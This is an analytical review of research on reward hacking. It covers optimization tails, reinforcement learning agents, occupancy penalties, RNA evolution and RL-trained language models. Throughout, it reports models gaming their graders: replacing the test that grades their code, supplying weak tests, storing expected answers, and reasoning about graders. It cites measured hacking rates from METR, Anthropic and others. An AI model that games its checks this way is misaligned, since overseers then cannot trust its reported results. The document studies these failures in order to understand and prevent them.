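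Random samples seldom include the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one they found scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for Llama's text, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to generate it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward at a KL divergence of about 13. By contrast, the heavy-tailed example above gains 15 in average reward at a KL divergence of 0.02.

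This is decent evidence that these two models have light tails in the range tested. It isn't conclusive, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences and a search can miss the worst of them. Kwa and colleagues also warn that future systems may get their rewards from sources with heavier tails, such as financial returns.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) makes the measurement for each prompt by applying an adapted Hill estimator to the scores, then uses the result to decide how strongly to select. The estimate is less biased when it uses only the very highest scores, but also noisier, because there are fewer of them. A more basic difficulty is that the scores alone don't show whether the high-scoring answers are good.

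Gui and colleagues checked this with answers whose correctness was known. They combined 13 reward models with five tasks, using 32 answers to each prompt, and asked whether the top four by score were correct less often than the average answer. This happened in 6 of the 65 combinations, all in a code-writing task. They then tested what predicts when capping n below 32 helps. The correctness of the top answers predicted this well, but so did the ordinary measure of how often a reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. The spread of the top scores was a poor predictor.

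In one of the six combinations, correctness peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 32. In three others, it fell from the start, by up to 17 points. The other two could still fail under stronger selection, because 32 answers contain almost no information about the top 1% of what a model can write.

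## Evidence from simulated agents and from evolution

Best-of-n sampling chooses from a fixed base distribution. A reinforcement learning agent starts by acting more or less at random, but its early rewards change what it tries next, so a count of its initial options might not predict where it ends up. Studies of simulated agents and of evolving RNA molecules offer some evidence on whether it does. Most measure only whether an optimizer reaches a high score, but a few also record whether it misses a separate goal.

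### Averages over random play

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, asked why reinforcement learning succeeds at some tasks and fails at others. They collected 155 deterministic tasks, of which 67 came from Atari games, 55 from computer-generated game levels and 33 from simple grid worlds. The tasks last 10 to 200 steps and have 3 to 18 possible actions. A program listed every state in each task and the effect of every action in that state, so they could calculate exactly how good each action was.

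Their central quantity is the random policy's Q-value, which is the average total reward of an agent that takes a given action in a given state and then chooses every later action uniformly at random. In a deterministic task, this is the equally weighted average reward of all plans that begin with that action. The calculation therefore uses the same measure as the plan count, but it compares the averages of groups of plans, whereas the bypass share divides the successful plans into two groups.

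The robot with the mop illustrates the difference. With five steps, 81 plans begin with each action:

| First action | Plans that end with a "clean" reading | Plans that end with a clean floor |
|---|---|---|
| Mop | 80 of 81 | 65 of 81 |
| Cover | 81 of 81 | 33 of 81 |
| Wait | 76 of 81 | 33 of 81 |

Covering the sensor has the highest average reward, by 1/81, if the reward is the final reading, while mopping has the highest by a wide margin if the reward is a clean floor. So an agent trained on the proxy that always took the action with the highest average would start by covering the sensor, even though most of the successful plans clean the floor.

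In 104 of the 155 tasks, always taking the action with the highest random-play average earns the best possible total reward. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 tasks (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%). The association is strong, but it doesn't show that PPO works by averaging over random play, since tasks with this property may be easier for other reasons.

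Laidlaw and colleagues also wrote a program that does this kind of averaging. It tries each possible action, follows it with m random continuations, keeps the action with the highest average reward and repeats this for the next step. It found an optimal policy with less experience than DQN, another standard learning algorithm, in more than half of the tasks.

For harder tasks, the program can try every sequence of k actions before the random continuations begin. With A actions and T steps, it then uses T²Aᵏm steps of experience in total, which equals

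T² · A^(k + log_A m).

The effective horizon is the smallest value of the exponent k + log_A m that gives the program at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. If only one of the Aᵀ plans earns any reward, the effective horizon is about T, and the program does no better than trying nearly every plan. If each correct action adds to the reward, the effective horizon is much shorter, even when the agent receives all the reward at the end.

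The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. With that value, the formula gives about 180 million steps of experience, while a worst-case calculation gives more than 10²⁵. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

The study also compared the effective horizon with cruder predictors, two of which are essentially counts. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the amount of experience an algorithm actually needed, over the tasks that it solved:

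| Prediction based on | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Number of state-action pairs | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random runs needed to visit every state-action pair | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The number of plans or state-action pairs thus predicts learning time poorly. The effective horizon predicts it much better because it depends on how the rewards are spread over the plans. It also correctly classified 86% of the tasks by whether PPO would solve them, compared with 61% for predicting success every time.

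Weighting all plans equally makes sense for an agent that starts at random, but not for one that starts with a trained policy. For 82 of the tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from a policy trained on human play or on similar tasks. They then recalculated the effective horizon, using that policy for the continuations. They report that the result accurately predicted how much the starting policy changed the amount of experience PPO needed. The numbers of plans and of state-action pairs can't predict this change, because they are the same for every starting policy. This is good evidence for taking the weights from the agent's starting behaviour.

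One weakness of these results is that an agent can solve a deterministic task by memorizing a single sequence of actions. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) therefore modified the tasks so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the modified tasks, choosing actions by their average return under random play still earned at least 95% of the best possible return. They also built a version of their program that estimates these averages with a neural network. It solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed. It sometimes failed where one of them succeeded, so random play doesn't account for everything these algorithms learn.

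### An experiment that would test bypassing

Both studies measure success by the reward the agent receives and don't record a separate goal, so an agent that got the best possible score by covering a sensor would count as a success. The studies support claims about which options agents can learn to take, but they don't establish whether those options bypass an intended goal.

One could test this by giving each task a goal and a proxy that the agent can raise either by achieving the goal or by bypassing it. Before training, researchers would calculate the bypass share for plans, policies and outcomes, and which choice scores better on average under random play. They would then train many agents on the proxy, each from a different random start, and record how many bypass the goal. Finally, they would duplicate some of the actions and train again. This would change several of the counts, so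 the predictions would differ from one another.

The robot example shows how much they can differ. Suppose the robot gets one point for a final reading of "clean" and loses 0.01 points for each covering and 0.001 for each mopping. In the second version, it has two mops that work equally well.

| Basis for the prediction | Bypasses with one mop | Bypasses with two mops |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the successful plans | 45% | 18% |
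| Random draw from the successful state-only policies | 67% | 40% |
| Random draw from the successful outcomes | 50% | 50% |
| Always the action with the best random-play average | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect maximizer | 0% | 0% |

The fourth row changes completely because the averages for covering and mopping are close. With one mop, the average final reading is 1/81 higher for covering than for mopping, which outweighs covering's extra penalty of 0.009. With the second mop, a random continuation is more likely to finish the mopping, so the difference falls to 1/256, which is less than the penalty. A perfect maximizer mops twice in both cases.

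These percentages come from an invented example and are not a forecast of what PPO would do. They show that the experiment could distinguish between an optimizer that draws from successful options and one that compares averages, which a single training run on an unmodified task could not do.

### Hacks that random behaviour rarely finds

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) have already done one part of this experiment, training agents on rewards with a planted error. They modified three simulated control tasks by adding bonuses that don't count towards the intended objective. In one, a robot arm should reach a target, but it also gets a one-time bonus of 50 points once it has spent 15 consecutive frames in a small region. The other two add a bonus for behaviour that makes a sensor malfunction, such as hitting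 the ground hard while moving fast.

According to the paper, random exploration is unlikely to trigger any of these bonuses, so a count of random action sequences would give them very little weight. A standard learning algorithm still exploited them. This is direct evidence about reward hacking, and it suggests that a bypass is not safe to ignore just because it is rare under random behaviour.

It is less of a problem for averages over random play, because an average depends on the size of a reward as well as its probability. If one random run in 100 earns a bonus of 50 points, the bonus adds half a point to the average. The agent's behaviour also changes during training. An arm that has learned to move smoothly may hold still in the right region far more often than one that twitches at random, and the original count then no longer describes what the arm is likely to try.

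### Penalties on actions and on states

*Correlated Proxies* weights state-action pairs using a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. Each pair's weight is the share of time the base policy spends there, with later steps counting for less. These weights form the policy's occupancy measure. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under these weights. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

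Hacking by this definition differs from bypassing the goal. Suppose a base policy gets the robot's floor clean in one run out of 100. A policy that cleans it in two runs and covers the sensor in the other 98 isn't hacking, although it nearly always bypasses the goal. The definition does exclude some silly cases, such as maximizing the negative of the true reward. Doing so also leads to bad results, but the negative was never a plausible proxy.

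The study tested five environments, including the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations that Pan and colleagues used. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone lowered the true reward below the base policy's level. A designer who checked only typical behaviour would have approved each of these proxies.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and the question is then what to measure the distance between. A penalty on action distributions compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in a given state. A penalty on occupancy measures compares how much time the policies spend in each state, or in each pair of state and action. The penalties in the following table use the χ² divergence, which for occupancy measures is the average of

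(new share / base share) − 1

over the pairs that the new policy visits. In the insulin simulation, the proxy gives too much importance to the cost of insulin, while the true reward measures the patient's health:

| Policy | Median true reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy without a penalty | −599.0 |
| Trained with a χ² penalty on action distributions | −74.8 |
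| Trained with a χ² penalty on state-action occupancy | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

The action penalty prevented the disaster but did not improve on the base policy. The occupancy penalty produced about 86% as much improvement as training on the true reward.

The difference arises because small changes in actions can add up. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision has a very similar action distribution, but the shortfalls accumulate and the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. Similarly, suppose a robot's base policy covers its sensor with probability 0.01% at each step, and another policy does so with probability 1%. The two differ by less than one percentage point at any step, but after 200 steps the base policy has covered the sensor with probability 2% and the other policy with probability 87%.

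A theorem in *Correlated Proxies* supports penalizing occupancy. Measure each policy's improvement over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward, and let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

as long as the new policy visits only pairs that the base policy also visits. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 4, for example, a proxy improvement of more than 1.2 standard deviations guarantees that the true reward has improved as well.

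The inequality follows from splitting the standardized proxy into r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the average error by at most √χ². Any proxy improvement beyond what the error can contribute must come from the true reward. Almost no penalty on action distributions gives a similar guarantee, because a tiny change in actions can lead to states where the error is huge.

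Results in the other environments were mostly similar. The state-action occupancy penalty did better than the action penalty in the epidemic simulation and in a small tomato-watering world, and slightly better in traffic (−1.15 thousand against −1.29 thousand). But an occupancy penalty that compared only states did worse in traffic than the action penalty, at −2.18 thousand, so the choice of unit still matters. The results come from five training runs for each setting and show the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer who couldn't measure the true reward would have trouble finding.

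These experiments test whether optimizers miss the goal, and they support comparing policies by the states and actions visited over whole runs. They give stronger evidence against comparing them by single actions than Pan and colleagues' rounding test does. They don't validate a bypass share, because the penalties measure the distance between policies, not the number of policies of each kind.

### When no penalty strength works

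Opryshko and colleagues tested whether occupancy penalties can separate hacking from improvement in four grid worlds. In each world they trained three policies. The frozen policy learned in a safe version where hacking was impossible and then stopped learning, the hacking policy learned from the flawed reward, and the oracle policy learned from the true reward. They scored each policy as J − λD, where J is its observed reward, D is the distance between its occupancy measure and the frozen policy's, and λ is the penalty strength. They then checked whether the oracle policy scores highest for at least one positive λ.

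The oracle policy beats the frozen one only if

λ < (J_oracle − J_frozen) / D_oracle.

If the hacking policy is farther from the frozen policy than the oracle policy is, the oracle policy beats the hacking one only if

λ > (J_hacking − J_oracle) / (D_hacking − D_oracle).

Suppose the frozen, oracle and hacking policies earn observed rewards of 1, 3 and 10, and the last two are at distances of 2 and 4 from the frozen policy. No λ makes the oracle policy score highest, because λ would have to be below 1 for it to beat the frozen policy and above 3.5 for it to beat the hacking policy. Any penalty large enough to make the hacking policy score below the frozen one also makes the oracle policy score below it.

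The table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which some λ worked. The soft policies choose better actions with higher probability, while the nearly greedy ones act at random with 5% probability and otherwise take the best action.

| Policies and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
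| Nearly greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Nearly greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Rocks and Diamonds, where no strength worked, has an especially profitable hack. The agent is meant to earn one point per step for each diamond it delivers and lose one for each rock, but a switch changes the observed reward for each rock to ten points.

This is a limitation, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees an improvement on the base policy, not that the best policy will rank first. In this analysis, Opryshko and colleagues ranked three existing policies and didn't train agents on the penalized reward. A trained agent might have found a fourth policy that was better than the frozen one and still close to it. *Correlated Proxies* reports that in its own tomato-watering experiment, true reward rose from 5.86 for the base policy to 9.17 with the occupancy penalty. The two studies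 used different base policies, which could account for much of the disagreement.

Their results show that the distance an optimizer must travel isn't a reliable sign of a bypass, because a large legitimate improvement can take an agent as far from its usual states as a hack does.

### How evolution finds RNA shapes

Evolution gives a cleaner comparison between two units. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide that folds back on itself, and the pattern of bonds in the folded chain is its shape. Many sequences fold into the same shape, just as many of the robot's plans lead to the same outcome. To predict which shapes evolution will find, one can give equal weight to every sequence or to every shape.

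Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, folded all 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) sequences of length 20 by computer and found only 11,219 shapes. The common shapes have up to ten billion times as many sequences as the rare ones, so counting sequences gives very different predictions from counting shapes.

They then simulated a population of 100 molecules that all started with the third most common shape. Random mutations changed single nucleotides, and Schaper and Louis recorded when each new shape first appeared. Each of 8,638 other shapes was one mutation away from some sequence with the starting shape. The most common of these typically appeared within about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, 3,705 of the 8,638 (43%) still hadn't appeared. They estimate that it would take more than ten trillion generations for all of them to appear.

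A simple formula explains most of this. If N molecules of length L mutate at rate μ per nucleotide, each generation produces about NLμ mutants. Let φ be the proportion of mutations that turn the current shape into a particular new one. If the population is diverse, the new shape has an even chance of having appeared after

ln 2 / (NLμφ)

generations, so a shape with a thousandth of the φ takes a thousand times as long. Discovery was slower than this in the RNA simulation, because neighbouring sequences tend to have similar mutants, but it remained roughly inversely proportional to φ.

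This proportion φ is a local count, covering the mutations available from the current shape, whereas a global count covers all 4²⁰ sequences. The two are roughly proportional, but Schaper and Louis show in the supplement that the global count predicts discovery less well. Many shapes never appeared although others with far fewer sequences did, and 2,580 shapes could not be reached by a single mutation. Where the search starts therefore matters too, as in the example of the restaurant nearest to Bob's house.

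A more common shape can take over a population even when a fitter one is possible. In a simulation with sequences of length 12, Schaper and Louis made two fitter shapes available to the population, and mutations produced the first about 45 times as often as the second. The first was much more likely to take over even when the second had a considerably larger advantage, because the first usually spread before the second could. The advantages were small, however (0.2% for the first shape), and at high mutation rates the population found the second shape fairly regularly.

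### Comparison with natural RNA

Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2015), in *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map strongly constrains the evolution*, compared both counts with natural non-coding RNA, which functions without encoding a protein, at lengths from 20 to 126 nucleotides. For each length, they folded random sequences by computer and estimated how many sequences share each resulting shape. They used these results to work out what to expect if every shape were equally likely to be drawn.

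The natural molecules matched the random sequences closely and were far from the random shapes. At length 55 there are about four trillion possible shapes, but roughly 0.1% of them account for about 75% of the sequences and about 75% of the natural molecules. Dingle and colleagues also counted stacks, which are unbroken runs of paired nucleotides. Their fitted formulas predict an average of about 7 stacks at length 100 if one draws sequences, and about 17 if one draws shapes. The counts in 214 natural structures agree with the first formula. Those structures came from experiments rather than from the folding program, which makes this check particularly useful.

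*Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* finds that random sequences also predict how often particular shapes occur in nature. It estimates that the most and least common shapes at length 100 differ in frequency by more than 50 orders of magnitude.

Counting sequences works here because mutations change sequences, not merely because it is the finer count. Distinguishing the isotopes of every carbon atom would make the count finer still but no more useful, since isotopes make no difference to mutation. For a trained agent, the corresponding unit would be the random choices in its training, but gradient descent isn't random in the way that mutation is.

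Evolution also provides no test of bypassing. Natural selection favours molecules that help an organism reproduce, but reproduction is not a proxy for something a designer wanted. The RNA studies instead support a claim about search. When random variation produces one kind of successful option far more often than another, the common kind has a large head start, which selection may never overcome. In a training process, this would be a reason to expect bypasses if they were the common kind, and an equally good reason not to expect them if they were the rare kind.

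Even for RNA, the match depends on which features one compares. *Random and Natural Non-Coding RNA Have Similar Structural Motif Patterns* finds that natural and random molecules have similar overall patterns but different numbers of bulges, loops and bonds. The original studies also assign one shape to each sequence, but a real molecule can fold in several ways, as García-Galindo, Ahnert and Martin (2023) point out in *The non-deterministic genotype–phenotype map of RNA secondary structure*. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* allows for this and still finds that some shapes are much more common than others, in RNA and in simplified models of proteins and self-assembling tiles.

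## Evidence from language models trained by reinforcement learning

When language models are trained by reinforcement learning, sampling their responses supplies the random variation that mutations supply in evolution. Developers start from a pretrained model, or base model, which has learned from a large body of text to give every possible next token a probability. A program then samples responses from the model, scores them and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. At first, the base model's probabilities determine how likely each response is to be sampled.

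All four units have counterparts here:

| Unit | Robot with the mop | Language model that writes code |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive action | Mopping, covering or waiting | One token |
| Plan | Five actions in a row | A complete response, or a complete run with tools |
| Policy | A rule for every state | The trained model |
| Outcome | Final floor and sensor | The resulting files and test results |

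A run in which the model uses tools isn't strictly a fixed plan, because the model would have written something else if a tool had returned a different error message. The proxy is often a set of automatic tests, and a response bypasses the goal if it passes them without solving the problem.

### Why nobody should count token strings equally

Suppose a model has 100,000 tokens, one of which ends the response, and a program draws tokens with equal probability until that one comes up. A particular response of 20 tokens is then 10⁴⁰⁰ times as likely as a particular response of 100 tokens. This ratio only reflects how the model's designers divided text into tokens, and developers don't sample this way, so it isn't evidence that a model will produce a 20-token shortcut that passes the tests rather than a 100-token honest solution. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning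 Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that uniform sampling would also eventually produce a correct solution, but only after an astronomical number of attempts.

A base model might write the long solution in one response out of 50 and the shortcut in one out of 500. These frequencies form the base distribution. Pope objects that calling training "sampling from a prior" predicts nothing until someone specifies the prior. Here the prior is the base distribution, and developers can measure it by sampling responses and counting each kind, which partly answers his objection. It is not yet known whether training preserves those proportions.

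### The closest policy that earns the reward

Suppose a base model answers a question with an honest solution 1.8% of the time and a bypassing one 0.2% of the time. Both earn a reward of 1, and all other responses earn 0. If we sample from the base model and keep only the rewarded responses, 10% of them are bypasses. Premise 2 is then exactly true when the measure is the base distribution.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that this filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base distribution of all those that always earn the reward. To see why, let p be the base distribution, P its probability of earning the reward, and p_R the distribution after filtering. For any q that contains only rewarded responses,

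KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_R) − log P.

The last term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only when q equals p_R. In the example, the smallest possible divergence is −log 0.02, or about 3.9.

They also argue that reinforcement learning tends towards this solution even when developers add no penalty for moving away from the base model. In one experiment, a small network labelled handwritten digits and earned a reward for any answer of the right parity, so for a 4 it could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. With reinforcement learning, the network reached high accuracy and stayed closer to the starting network than it did when trained on an arbitrary set of acceptable labels. In another experiment, they trained a language model on science questions in four ways. The two methods that used the model's own responses kept it closer to the base model than the two that used a fixed set of examples, whether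 or not the method also penalized wrong answers.

The experiments were mainly about forgetting, which grew with the divergence from the base model. They support the idea that training favours solutions near the base model, but not that it finds the nearest one. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated labels that minimize the divergence, and training on those labels preserved earlier skills better than reinforcement learning did.

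Their theorem says that policy gradient methods, which include most of the reinforcement learning methods for language models, converge to the closest rewarded policy under certain conditions. But their argument treats training as a series of exact projections, and small gradient steps can end up elsewhere. Consider a model that stores one adjustable number for each complete response to a single question and converts these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If π(y) is the current probability of response y and J is the current probability of a reward, an average gradient step raises the number for a rewarded response in proportion to

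π(y)(1 − J).

A response that is nine times as common therefore gets nine times the increase. The most common rewarded response eventually has all the probability, whereas filtering would have left it with 90%.

This brings back the splitting problem. If the honest 1.8% consists of 1,000 wordings with a probability of 0.0018% each, and the bypass has only one wording, the bypass is the most common rewarded response and comes to dominate. This example isn't a forecast, because a real network shares its parameters among similar responses, so increasing the probability of one wording also raises the others. But the result depends on which responses training treats as similar, as well as on the base distribution.

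### Does training go beyond the base model?

The base distribution would be a poor guide if training regularly produced responses that the base model almost never gives. Yue and colleagues tested this by sampling many answers to each problem from base models and from their trained versions. They counted a problem as solved if any of k answers was correct, a measure known as pass@k. A model that answers a problem correctly in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts.

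The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on mathematics, programming and visual problems. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, single-attempt success rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the proportion of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

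Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in one set, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 questions that the base model had answered. They also found that the trained model's answers to two problems were as predictable for the base model as its own more typical answers. This second check is weaker because it averages over tokens. A 1,000-token answer with an average perplexity of only 1.2 still has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹.

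A smaller test in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is consistent with the main result. The test used 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But in another experiment there, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% under a lenient scoring rule. The paper describes this as a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

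The main argument for the opposite view is based on longer training. ProRL (2025), which introduced a method for prolonged reinforcement learning, claimed that the method expands what a model can reason about. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which four of ProRL's developers co-wrote, compared two ProRL models with their base model on 3,404 questions, allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model did not, but failed on 175 that the base model solved.

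On graph-colouring puzzles, one of these models succeeded on 96% of single attempts, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, it still outperformed the base model at the largest number of attempts tested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model, if developers choose a suitable sequence of problems.

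Wu and colleagues note that a language model normally gives every permitted string some positive probability. The relevant question is therefore whether a response is common enough under the base model to appear in a realistic number of samples. Most of the responses that training finds seem to be common enough, but there are exceptions. Simple filtering would turn every occasional success into a reliable one, so it is harder to reconcile with the 175 lost questions. These losses suggest that learning on some questions changes what the model does on others.

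These studies count correct answers, so they don't measure the share of bypasses. Still, if training mostly amplifies what the base model already does, a bypass the base model sometimes writes should worry developers more than one it almost never writes.

### Changing the base distribution

A more direct test is to change the starting distribution and see whether bypassing changes too. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary work of this kind at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers further trained pretrained models on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, Claude always hacks its rewards, and in the other it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it.

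In the largest model, the measured rate of reward hacking was 4.7% without the documents, 9.1% after the first set and 3.5% after the second. In a separate model called Haiku, the rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. Two of the other models each failed to respond to one of the sets. A cruder kind of hack, in which the model replaces the test that grades its code, remained very rare. After light training on answer formats, Haiku attempted it in 0.09% of cases with the first set of documents and 0.02% without any documents.

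More realistic training then removed most of the difference. Test replacement fell to zero or nearly zero in every version, and only slight differences in the subtler hacks remained. So changing the starting distribution can shift behaviour in the expected direction, but most of that effect can later disappear, depending on what developers reward afterwards.

But the fading may not be complete. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues first trained the models on helpful answers, after which none of them reasoned much about how to maximize reward. When the researchers then rewarded hacking, all the models hacked more, but those trained earlier on the documents about Claude hacking reasoned about reward much more often than the others. Sampling just before this last stage would have missed the difference. The documents contained about 90 to 150 million tokens of unusually concentrated text,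 so ordinary pretraining may have smaller effects.

### How a rare bypass takes over

A bypass has to appear in at least one sampled response before training can reward it. GRPO reinforces only responses with above-average rewards, so it changes nothing when all the responses to a question earn the same reward. For example, if some responses are honest solutions and the rest are bypasses, but all get full marks, GRPO does not make either kind more likely.

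Whether a rare bypass appears during training depends heavily on the number of samples. With the same base distribution, a bypass that has a probability of one in 100,000 per response has about a 40% chance of appearing within 200 steps at 256 responses per step, and an 87% chance at 1,024 responses per step.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied 325 training runs on programming problems, using models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In one environment, the model could earn full reward by supplying its own weak tests, and in the other by passing only the examples in the question. For each run, Deng et al. recorded the first step at which at least half of the responses were hacks.

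Models that hacked more often before training didn't always reach the onset of hacking sooner. Even with the same starting model, the order of the problems, the number of responses per problem and the learning rate all made a large difference. Chance also made a large difference. When Deng and colleagues estimated the typical onset from five runs, their estimate differed by an average of 24% from the result of five more runs with identical settings.

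They then built a simulator that starts from the base model's frequencies of correct, hacking and other responses on each problem. It uses ten runs of the smaller model to estimate how rewarding a response to one problem changes the responses to others. It predicted the median onset of hacking for eight new training set-ups of the larger model with an average error of 11%. They also used it to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training with the same starting model and problems, hacking took over about 97% later with these orderings than with four standard ones.

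This seems to be the best available evidence on the role of the base distribution. The simulator needs that distribution as an input, but also needs a model of how training changes behaviour. The study covers only two loopholes, and it predicts when hacking will dominate, not what proportion of finished models will hack.

One of its observations contradicts simple filtering more directly. In the environment with visible examples, far more responses passed the examples with a faulty general method than by just storing the expected answers, yet storing answers eventually dominated. This is possibly because storing answers works on almost any problem, whereas a faulty method passes only by luck.

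Suppose the faulty method appears in 5% of responses and is rewarded in 20% of them, while storing answers appears in 0.5% and is always rewarded. Among rewarded responses, the faulty method is twice as common. But if habits carry over from one problem to another, and each round of training multiplies a habit's weight by e raised to its average reward, storing answers overtakes the faulty method in the third round.

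Models that learn to hack on one problem don't always hack on others. The research group EleutherAI reports in *Investigating reward hacking* that producing hacks by reinforcement learning was harder than expected. It used about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit, and suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily generalize hacking from one problem to another. GPT-OSS models did so much more readily in its supervised tests. Deng and colleagues also used Qwen 3 models, and theirs hacked a great deal. The results may differ because in each of Deng and colleagues' environments one trick worked on every problem.

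*SimHack* cites Anthropic's November 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, as another report that training finds and amplifies rare hacks. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) similarly argues that reward hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on badly specified rewards. According to Deng and colleagues, Prime Intellect's work found that the initial frequency of hacking helps predict when hacking takes over. The two findings are compatible, because a frequency can help predict a result without determining it.

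### Rates that vary with the task

Measured rates of reward hacking in finished models vary widely between sets of tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's model o3 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The model hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it hacked in every run. METR suggests that seeing the entire scoring function on RE-Bench made it easier to exploit and drew the model's attention to that possibility. Harder tasks or different software around the model could also explain the gap.

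The wording of a prompt can also affect the rate of reward hacking, though not always in the expected direction. In one comparison in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt also asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

Hacking rates also differ between models on the same tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version trained further by reinforcement learning. The odds of a hack are about 27 times as high for R1-Zero. The survey calls the difference suggestive evidence about reinforcement learning in one family of models, and warns against pooling rates from different tests.

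In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked 8% of the time after training, while models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families did so 45% to 50% of the time. The small model showed little sign of having learned how its evaluator could go wrong. A bypass may therefore exist in an environment but have almost no weight for a model that can't work it out.

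*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined five sets of tasks for AI agents and found that confirmed violations generally increased with each release until GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had fewer. The comparison didn't control for the models' access to the internet or to earlier versions of the code, so some of the differences may be due to unequal opportunities to hack.

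No single bypass rate holds across tasks. Anyone who predicted o3's behaviour on RE-Bench from its behaviour on HCAST would have been wrong. This doesn't make every measure useless, because a language model's distribution depends on its prompt. We should expect different rates on different tasks even if the base distribution is the right measure. The METR figures count against a general bypass share, but they describe a trained model and include no matching figures for its base model on the same tasks. They therefore don't show whether sampling a base model on a particular task predicts what training on that task will produce.

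The available evidence from before and after training favours an intermediate view. The base distribution largely determines which bypasses are likely to appear in training. Their growth then depends on how reliably they earn rewards, how well they transfer between problems and how common the honest alternatives are. Filtering the base distribution may still be a fair approximation for a short training run on one question, but it can rank the wrong bypass first for a long run on many questions.

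Even estimating the starting rate is difficult. If a model bypasses the goal in one response out of 1,000, an audit of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of finding no such response. A training run with 256 responses per step would produce about 51 of them in its first 200 steps, even if the rate didn't grow. EleutherAI has tried to estimate how likely rare exploits are by steering a model towards them and correcting for the steering. Early in training, its estimates of the absolute rate were too low by orders of magnitude.

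Another difficulty is that when a model reasons about its grader, a frequency measured under one apparent grader may not hold under another. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about their graders without special prompting, according to reports that include METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment of that severity. It has since added tests, including a misconfigured security exercise with no legitimate solution.
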